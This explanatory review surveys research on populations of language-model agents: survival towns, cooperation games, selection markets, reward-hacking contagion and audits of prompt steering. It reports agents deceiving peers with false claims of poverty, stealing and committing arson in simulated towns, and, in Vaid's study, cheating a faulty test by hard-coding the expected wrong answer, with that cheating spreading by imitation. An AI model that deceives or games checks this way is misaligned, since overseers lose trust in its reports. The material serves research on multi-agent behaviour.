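The researchers also ran larger populations with food, in which agents could reproduce until there were 60 of them. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and frequently tried to reproduce. To look for collective movement, the researchers measured how closely agents' directions matched:

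φ = |Σ uᵢ| / N

Here uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction agent i moves, or zero if it stays still, and N is the number of agents. If all agents move the same way, φ is 1. Early on, GPT-4.1-mini populations had episodes with φ above 0.8, but these weakened once energy was plentiful.

Simpler explanations could account for this apparent coordination under scarcity. Agents that head for the same patch of food move in the same direction even if they ignore one another. Small groups also line up by chance. If agents move independently in random directions, the average φ is about 0.89/√N, which is 0.4 for five agents and 0.2 for twenty.

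### Five towns with different models

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tested whether groups of agents could share a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake, without using it up. Most models at the time failed. Newer models still differ greatly in how well they keep a population alive, although this evidence comes from a different kind of simulation.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town had ten agents in the same ten roles, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

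An agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging it costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. It can also ask other agents for credits or steal them. Agents can punch each other, but they die only if their energy runs out or the town votes to remove them.

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the experiment, and cover punches, thefts and arson:

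| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes and most disagreement | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (died out in about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (died out within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |

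Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcome each time. They do not say how many times they ran each one, and the figures come from one representative run per town. Most of the models were cheaper versions, not each company's best. The differences between towns are large enough to take seriously, but the exact numbers could easily change in another run.

The crime rate does not explain which towns survived. The Grok town averaged about 46 crimes a day before it died out, while the Gemini town averaged about the same number over 15 days and lost no one. Thefts may still have left some Grok agents unable to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but died because they did not do what was necessary to survive.

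The set-up encouraged some of the conflict. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways an agent could restore its "influence", one of its needs, but also warned that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist was told to "take what you can". The designers also supplied the town hall, the first constitution and the voting rules, and a separate language model implemented successful proposals.

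Every town had these roles and tools, so they cannot explain why the towns differed, and it is impossible to say how much crime or government would have arisen without them. The agents used their institutions far more than they extended them. Across all five towns, they added only two tools, which they used nine times in total.

### What happened when models shared a town?

Behaviour in the mixed town still depended strongly on the model. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes there, fewer than the company's figure of 352, and attribute 216 of them to two Gemini agents. They also compared how often each model committed crimes in the mixed town and in its own town:

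| Model | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The fall in Grok's crime rate is the best evidence for this. However, the three Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist, while the Grok town's figure covers all ten roles. A fairer comparison would use only those three roles in both towns.

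The evidence that Claude agents learned to misbehave is much weaker. All three violations came from one agent, Kade, on a single day. A Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home twice, along with the town library, and Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. These were three of more than 4,000 actions during the run. They look more like retaliation than adopting a new norm.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI notes that seven of the ten had died by then, which would reduce crime anyway.

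The survivors tried to replace some of the agents that had died. They passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, adopted a protocol for welcoming it and published a letter to it. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

### The town that almost always agreed

The Claude town was orderly and productive, but only about seven of its 332 votes opposed a proposal. The voting rule could partly explain this. A proposal passed as soon as seven of the ten agents, including its author, supported it, so voting could end before opponents voted.

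This effect is too small to explain the result. Suppose one of the other nine agents opposed every proposal, the other eight supported every proposal, and they voted in random order. Voting would stop at the sixth vote in favour, and the opponent would vote before then on two-thirds of proposals. About 10% of all votes would therefore be against, compared with 2% in the Claude town.

The agents agreed despite instructions to think critically and not to vote for everything, so their agreement was not simply obedience. It may not have come from discussion either, since ten copies of one model could approve the same proposals because they judge them in the same way. Asking isolated copies to vote on those proposals would show how much the town's debates contributed.

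The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they were not always honest. Akkil and colleagues used another model to search for deception and then checked its findings against the town's records. They confirmed 18 false claims of poverty, in which agents asked for credits while already holding some. No other town had as many, but the count is inflated because the same claim sent to five agents counts five times. The Grok town, which had four confirmed cases, also had much less time to accumulate them. Still, a shortage of credits evidently led some Claude agents to deceive others.

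### When the budget is real money

In these simulations, energy is a number that the software controls. OpenLife, a 2026 project, gave six agents computing budgets and let them work on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Its developers report that the agents became more spontaneous and more distinct from one another, formed some social structure, and earned a first income from outside. The project had no comparison group without budgets, so it is unclear whether the threat of running out contributed to these changes.

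One of the agents has published its own financial accounts. It spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days, according to samiopenlife's *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*. All five of its ways of earning money failed within the first 40 days, so it turned to work it could still do, mainly writing articles.

The agent's budget of $30 a day comes to exactly $2,370 over 79 days, so it spent its full allowance even though its income covered only about 2% of its costs. Reviewers of a paper about the agent objected that its budget came from outside, and samiopenlife accepts this point in *The paper got rejected here is what it cost*. As long as someone keeps paying, the agent can survive without earning money.

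### Does scarcity create coordination?

None of these studies compared a population whose agents could die with an otherwise identical one whose agents could not. In TerraLingua, agents could starve, and they aged even when food was plentiful. In Emergence World, every agent needed credits to live. The best evidence that scarcity encourages coordination is that TerraLingua's groups fought more when food was abundant, but the shape of the food supply changed along with its amount, so the amount alone may not explain the difference.

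The evidence that scarcity reveals what models already tend to do is much stronger. Under the same rules, some models killed while others shared, and some towns passed laws while the GPT-5-mini town never voted. The sentence about a game suggests that these tendencies also depend on the prompt. Populations often died out before they could develop much further. Two of the five towns died out, and TerraLingua's most prolific writers lasted little more than a lifetime.

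A useful next experiment would run the same towns with energy that never falls, using several models and enough repetitions to measure the variation between runs. If agents still formed governments and committed crimes at the same rates, scarcity would have little effect on either.

Death only shrinks a population unless new agents replace the dead. No town in Emergence World gained a new agent. In TerraLingua, offspring inherited their parents' personality scores, so which agents survived could in principle change the population over generations. But agents without personality scores produced artifacts that were just as complex on average, which suggests that inherited traits contributed little to that complexity.

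## What do selection and imitation favour in a population of agents?

Removing agents changes a population lastingly only if the survivors pass something on, which for language-model agents is usually text. On the message board, an operator could select agents by shutting down those that draw the fewest replies. If newcomers also received the instructions of the most successful agents, strategies would be selected too. If readers voted on posts and software hid the unpopular ones, selection would act on artifacts, and a good post could remain after the agent that wrote it was gone.

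Selection and imitation can favour different things. In TerraLingua, for example, a text may spread even if its author leaves no offspring. Strategies can also spread without any deaths, when agents imitate others that seem to be doing well.

### When cooperators win and when cheats do

The replicator equation is the standard description of how strategies gain and lose ground. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ for that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. Then:

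dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The equation describes survival, and it also describes imitation if agents meet at random and copy more successful partners with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

Suppose each agent acts once as a donor and once as a recipient. A donor can pay a cost c = 1 to give the recipient a benefit b = 2. Cheats never give. Cooperators give unless they know that the recipient is a cheat, and they recognize a cheat with probability q. If x is the share of cooperators, the payoffs are:

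- Cooperators: bx − c[x + (1 − x)(1 − q)]
- Cheats: b(1 − q)x

Start with half the population cooperating. If cooperators recognize cheats 80% of the time, a cooperator earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a cheat earns 0.2, so cooperation spreads. If they recognize cheats only 40% of the time, a cooperator earns 0.2 and a cheat earns 0.6, so cheating spreads. The table follows the share of cooperators in steps of one time unit:

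| Step | Cheats recognized 80% of the time, half cooperate at first | Cheats recognized 80% of the time, a fifth cooperate at first | Cheats recognized 40% of the time, half cooperate at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 19% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | over 99% | 11% | under 1% |

The middle column shows that cooperators need sufficient numbers as well as good information. They do better than cheats only when q(b − c)x > c(1 − q), which here means they must make up more than 25% of the population. Below that, they rarely meet one another and keep losing payoff by helping cheats they fail to recognize.

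The equation cannot produce a new strategy, because a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. In agent populations, a language model usually writes the new strategies, and the model's tendencies can change the population even when selection does not.

### The Donor Game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a richer version of this game over ten generations:

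1. Each of 12 agents writes a one-sentence strategy and starts with 10 units of a resource.
2. In each of 12 rounds, software pairs the agents. One of them, the donor, gives up as many units as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that number. Agents alternate between the roles and never meet the same partner twice.
3. Before deciding, the donor sees what share the recipient gave away in its last turn as donor, what that partner had given away before, and so on, up to three rounds back.
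4. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and their prompt tells them to modify this advice to create their own strategy.

Every agent ends with 10 units if nobody donates, while the average is 30,720 if every donor gives away everything. But the prompt told agents to maximize their own final holdings, and a donor never meets its recipient again, so donating increases an agent's holdings only if later partners reward a good reputation.

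Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations for each of three models, all now old. Final holdings grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. The Claude agents' strategies also became more elaborate. One from the first generation started by donating 40% and then averaged what earlier donors had given. One from the tenth started at 62%, weighted the three previous donations differently, and gave less to recipients that had been stingy.

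Even with Claude, two of the five populations failed to build cooperation. These two had the lowest average donations in the first generation, 44% and 47%, while the other three started at 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population starting below some threshold is bound to fail, as in the middle column of the table above. The results are consistent with this idea, but five runs are too few to establish it.

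The researchers also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. This option helped Claude populations, whose agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

It is less clear whether selection caused the growth in cooperation. Suppose agents' opening donations average m in one generation, s among the survivors and n among the newcomers. Survivors and newcomers each make up half of the next generation, so its average changes by:

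(s − m) + (n − s)/2

The term s − m measures selection, and n − s measures how newcomers differ from the survivors whose strategies they read. If the population and its survivors both average 50% and newcomers choose 58%, the average rises to 54% even though selection had no effect. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. The more generous agents survived in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, but the researchers call this effect quite weak. Claude's tendency to write generous strategies may therefore explain much of the result.

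### Newer models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models in a different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which it then turned into programs. In a population of 12 players, those with higher payoffs were copied more often, until one attitude had taken over. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would win as often as its share of the starting population, which provides a neutral control. Averaging the published results over all twelve combinations of model and prompt gives:

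| Aggressive players at the start | Moves flipped by mistake | Aggression wins if payoffs do not matter | Aggression actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 13% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 42% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 65% |

Selection favoured cooperation when players made no mistakes. With mistakes, the outcome was close to chance on average, probably because one accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations. However, results differed greatly between models. For example, aggression won 77% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash under one of the prompts.

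The models were told which attitude to take when writing strategies, so these results don't show which attitude they would choose. No new strategies appeared during selection either. For all four models, having the model criticize and rewrite its own strategies brought the payoffs of aggressive strategies closer to those of cooperative ones, so further gains in skill could weaken the advantage of cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites later work by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the population as a whole, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

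### Selection for something nobody asked for

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment with the control that the Donor Game study lacked. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their system prompts, received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Software replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

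One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token of output. In the neutral control, there was no money, and software removed two random agents per round and copied random parents. Each condition had ten runs:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
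| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, an average agent lost roughly 210 units per round in either of the two markets and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

Charging agents for tokens made accuracy collapse, although no rule penalized correct answers. An agent that writes out the steps of a long multiplication uses more tokens and is more often right, so selecting against long answers also selected against correct ones. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, and their prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

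No agent was deliberately gaming the market. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rule, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory. As in Avida, people designed the rewards, but here the population also changed in a way that the rewards did not specify.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, which had no selection, by 29 percentage points, about half the rise in the market that fined mistakes. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model may also tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. If so, this tendency added to the effect of selection for accuracy, and selection for brevity had to overcome it.

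### Cheating by example

Agents can also adopt a strategy simply because they have seen it. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the supplied tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it broke this rule, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

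Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. How often they cheated depended strongly on what they had seen:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
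| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In other experiments, most agents copied the cheat even though an automatic label marked it as rejected.

Agents probably copied cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Any visible cheat also shows a method that works, whatever its label. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In the replicator equation, agents imitate success, but these agents also imitated cheats that had officially failed.

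In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, without an example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not that sentence.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat differed widely between models. Seeing just one raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every task or every Claude model. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

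The habit of cheating also carried over to new tasks. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, this time starting with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency therefore depended mainly on the text of the conversation, and little of it carried over through the notes.

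Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

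Not all of this cheating was imitation. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, but about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents (11%) cheated. Many of them probably cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. The task mattered even more. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheat. If the comparison of 44% and 2% pools both problems, it overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour, because hardly any agents on the second problem had one.

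On the first problem, though, the networks did organize themselves in an unwanted way. A shared habit spread through local contact even though every agent's instructions forbade it. The runs ended after five rounds, so it is unknown whether the habit would have lasted.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings, which held it to 12% in the networks instead of 30%. Early warnings worked better. After a warning in a team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted.

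### Who can copy whom?

The pattern of connections also affects useful discoveries. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, studied groups playing Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining items to make new ones. Players start with air, earth, fire and water, and can combine fire and water to make steam. The game has 720 items, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, according to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025).

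Some items require discoveries from separate lines of work. Wool, for example, needs both scissors and a sheep, so a group that works only on tools will not find it. If every agent sees every discovery immediately, they may all follow the first promising line. Small groups that rarely meet can follow different lines and combine the results later.

Nisioti and colleagues compared fully connected groups of six agents with groups split into pairs, whose members sometimes visited another pair for 50 steps. The split groups found more items in 200 steps, but for the GPT-3.5 agents this held only when the software automatically gave every new item to all the finder's current neighbours. When agents had to notice and repeat one another's combinations themselves, they often failed, and the two kinds of group performed alike.

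The partly connected groups also won when the players were simple programs that combined items at random. So the advantage seems to come from the structure of the game and from reliable copying, not from anything particular to language models. GPT-3.5 was a weak player and explored no better than chance when alone. Vaid's experiments show that newer agents copy readily, so their connections may matter more. A later study of the same game, *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), treats the rule for who shares what with whom as a program that can respond to the state of the group.

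The same structure may also slow the spread of bad habits. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to each other and 34% in networks with random links, but the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

### Programs and words under selection

Selection can also act directly on artifacts, while the language model only produces the variants. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two or more programs called warriors run in the same memory, usually of 8,000 cells. Each is written to crash its opponents and be the last one running. As in the soups of self-copying programs, instructions and data share memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code.

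*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. In each round, the software searched for a warrior that could beat the winners of all earlier rounds, then added it to the opponents for the next round. To preserve variety, the search grouped candidates by how much memory they used and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best in each group. The search performed worse without this step.

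A changing set of opponents produced more versatile warrior programs than a fixed one. Warriors that evolved against a single human-written opponent could beat or tie only 28% of human-written warriors on average. Over successive rounds against a growing list of opponents, warriors did increasingly well against human-written ones they had not faced before, and one beat or tied about 85% of these.

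Across 96 runs from different starting warriors, the warriors' behaviour became more alike from run to run, while their source code stayed as varied as before. This suggests that the model was not just writing the same program each time. The convergence was weak, however, and visible only in the statistics of many runs. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each warrior's scores against 317 human-written opponents. Part of the convergence may come from this measure, since any two warriors that beat nearly every opponent have similar scores.

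Change within each run also slowed. The researchers expected some of this, because each new opponent makes less difference as the list grows. An arms race can therefore settle down even though the goal keeps changing, at least when the old opponents never improve.

Suzuki and Arita (2025), in *Evolutionary ecology of words*, used the language model Gemma-2 to decide who wins, rather than a simulator as in *Digital Red Queen*. Each individual on a grid carried the name of an animal. When two met, the model judged which animal was stronger, and the winner's name replaced the loser's. Occasionally, the model also changed a name to that of a similar animal.

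In ten small runs, one name or a few related names usually took over, but these differed from run to run. Some runs ended with tigers, others with whales or extinct predators such as *Spinosaurus*. A longer run, with 200 individuals on a larger grid, moved from blue whales to venomous snakes and poison frogs, and finally to the parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria. In all, 3,704 different names appeared.

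The number of names is weak evidence of open-endedness. If the mutation rate was 5%, as in the small runs, the model proposed about 20,000 changes over the 2,000 steps, which could yield thousands of names without selection. The larger grid was also much emptier, so individuals met less often and strong names had fewer chances to take over. Repeating the run with each contest decided by a coin toss would show how much the model's judgements mattered. The move towards venom and disease is more interesting because it suggests that the names came to reflect several meanings of "stronger", though all of these meanings came from the model's associations.

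### Ten thousand agents and one proof

An outside checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof regardless of what the agents think of it. In September 2026, OpenAI used a large population of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even if the motion starts smoothly. The agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

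OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents worked in groups and could exchange messages within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and found it 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents wrote far more than they sent to one another.

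People directed the search at several points:

- They chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches.
- After about 100 agents had solved a related problem without viscosity, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.
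- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The successful group received such prompts.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Like the partly connected groups in Little Alchemy 2, the agents followed separate lines of work and occasionally exchanged ideas, but here people and software controlled when ideas passed between groups.

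OpenAI does not describe how the agents within a group divided the work, whether any led, or how they settled disagreements. It also reports no comparison with the same number of agents working alone. The proof therefore shows what a directed population can achieve, but not how much its members organized themselves or how much exchanging messages helped.

A set goal also changes what counts as success. The operators could stop when they had a proof, and the proof assistant Lean, which checks every logical step, confirmed it after another 17 hours of work by GPT-6 Astra. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check was faulty, and agents learned from one another how to satisfy it. An undirected population may have no check. Its habits and artifacts spread because agents keep using and copying them. The Donor Game, the token market and the cheating networks all show that agents can do this whether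 or not the results are good.

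## How much reported emergence comes from the prompt or the model's training?

Orderly behavior in a population of agents may have explanations other than self-organization. The prompt may have included instructions that produced the order. The model may have reproduced the expected result of an experiment familiar from its training data. Copies of the same model may also have behaved alike without influencing one another. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a separate control.

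### Controls for the rival explanations

Researchers can test whether a behaviour comes from the prompt by deleting the suspect sentence, or replacing it with neutral wording, and running the experiment again. The sentence can be hard to find because it may not mention the behaviour. In the arithmetic experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, for example, coordination depended on general advice to check the workspace again. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms form among agents, tested several alternatives to its standard prompt. One removed the guidance about an agent's internal state, and another described the agent's tendency to cooperate without giving a number. A third changed only the verbs, because a verb that presents an action as helping the group may itself encourage cooperation.

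In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) tested whether models recognize the naming game by asking them about it. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice, and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would come to agree.

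A correct answer shows what a model knows, but not whether it uses that knowledge when it plays. The question also invites the model to look for a resemblance. As a stronger control, Barrie and Törnberg suggest a game that no training text describes, though they admit that inventing a scientifically interesting one is hard. Another option is to use a model trained only on texts older than the experiment.

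To test whether copies simply behave alike, researchers can compare agents that interacted with agents that did not. Giving each agent a private store did this in the arithmetic experiment. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found a way to do it with conversations that had already taken place. In each round of their game, one GPT-5 agent described an abstract shape and another had to pick it out. People who play this game repeatedly shorten their descriptions to names such as "the dinosaur". The researchers then built pseudo-pairs by matching rounds from different pairs that had described the same shape at a similar stage. The two halves of a pseudo-pair had never met. (The shuffled guesses in Riedl's number game served a similar purpose.)

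In real pairs of agents, 97.9% of turns contained wording that both partners used, compared with 98.2% in pseudo-pairs, so the high rate in real pairs is not evidence that the agents had agreed on a vocabulary. Among people, the odds of shared wording were about seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. However, the agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two would overlap, which made it hard to detect partners' influence on each other with this measure. A finer measure, how often shared expressions recurred, showed a modest difference between real and pseudo-pairs of agents.

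### An audit of 576 simulations

The largest check of how often studies leave room for these explanations is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), in its version of September 2026. The auditors searched four databases for simulations of collective behaviour published between December 2022 and May 2026, and found 576 studies in 350 papers. They judged each study by six principles, whose initials give the audit its name:

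| Principle | What a study had to do to meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents at least one attribute, such as an age, a personality, values or a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Let one agent's output affect another's input, through text or a shared environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Have agents act repeatedly and keep some history or internal state | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Have prompts in which fewer than three of six language models found steering towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
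| Unawareness | Have instructions from which fewer than three of six models could identify the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Compare its results with data on real people | 36.1% |

Across all six models, the judges recognized the experiment in 65.2% of cases and found constraining instructions in 50.6%. Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, while 91.1% clearly violated at least one. The rest left out information that the auditors needed. The auditors regard the shares in the table as upper bounds because such gaps were common and were excluded from the percentages.

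The figure of 14 sounds worse than it is. If studies met each principle independently of the others, the shares in the table imply that about 4% would meet them all. Most of the failures come from the last three principles, and a study can fail Realism without casting doubt on whether its agents organized themselves.

The share of prompts counted as constraining also depends heavily on which model judges them. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. The auditors checked 33 simulations by hand, and the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged assigned personality traits, which the human judges considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

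The auditors also conclude that newer models recognize experiments more often, because older models had a recognition rate of only 50.8% in a pilot review. But that review covered just 39 papers, so the difference may come from the papers rather than the models.

The audit mainly concerns claims about human behaviour. The auditors say that their principles do not apply to studies of whether a particular population of machines behaves in a certain way. Such a study need not match human data, and it may give every agent the same profile precisely to test what happens. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) discuss a further difficulty for claims about people in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Models tend to act like an "average persona", with too little of the variety found in real populations. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed measured that variety. Low variety matters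 for studies of agents too, because it makes copies more likely to agree without influencing one another.

The audit's results for its ten open-ended agent societies, the closest match to undirected populations, differ from the average. Models recognized these societies in only 25% of cases, compared with 84% for strategic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Steering was more common than recognition. The published percentages imply that only three of the eight societies with enough information met Minimal-Control, while seven met Unawareness. With so few cases the shares are rough, but they suggest that the prompt is a bigger concern than recognition in such societies.

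### Five experiments run again

The auditors then repeated five published experiments, first in their original form and then with changes to meet the principles. Three of the effects became weaker and one remained. In the fifth experiment, messages had originally kept their meaning fairly well but lost it quickly after the changes. The auditors chose experiments that had complete public code and violated Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so the results cannot show how often published effects fail in general.

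Thirty agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds. The original prompt told them to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits one's existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56% of agents believed the story at the end, and without it 33% did. The gap remained when the auditors reworded the prompts. The instruction therefore accounted for a large part of the effect, but not all of it.

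**Social balance.** According to balance theory, three people tend towards stable patterns, such as all being friends or two friends sharing an enemy. The original experiment told each agent who was friends with whom. In the new version, agents had personalities and had to infer these relationships from conversation, and balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%. The auditors attribute much of the fall to the models no longer recognizing the theory. However, hiding the relationships also removed information that agents needed to seek balance, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall came from each change. Balance was still more common at the end than among the 64 possible starting patterns, of which only 5 (8%) were balanced, if both members of each pair must see their relationship the same way. The agents in the new version tended to be friendly to everyone, which may explain why so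 many groups still ended up balanced.

In the **telephone game**, fifteen agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. When the auditors removed this instruction, the message lost its meaning faster, which fits the earlier finding from transmission chains that texts change more when instructions are looser. Agents without the instruction did not differ significantly from agents told to be as *inaccurate* as possible, but the difference was close to significant (p = 0.079), so the result does not show that the two groups behaved alike.

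In the original herd-effect experiment, an agent read how many others had chosen each answer to a question and could then change its own. In the new version, it talked with agents that favoured another answer. The odds of an agent changing its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original, and under some conditions the herd effect disappeared in the new version. But a vote count is clearer evidence than a short conversation, so even an agent with no knowledge of the classic experiments might change its answer more often in the original.

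**Network growth.** Agents joined a network one at a time and chose up to three friends from a list that showed how many friends everyone had. A few agents became very popular. When the auditors hid the numbers and had each newcomer talk to every member before choosing, the network was still unequal, and its shape did not differ significantly.

The auditors' claim that collective effects "often vanish or reverse" is stronger than these figures support. The fake-news and telephone experiments are the clearest evidence that a single instruction can produce much of a reported effect, because the auditors could remove that instruction without changing anything else. Four of the five experiments also used old models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 or GPT-4o mini).

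### Changes that should not matter

A prompt can also shape a result even when it doesn't steer the agents. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in two papers from 2026, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* in May and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* in October. In one experiment, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt told both to be strategic and maximize their payoff, but the description was formatted as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose and 23.0% with the list.

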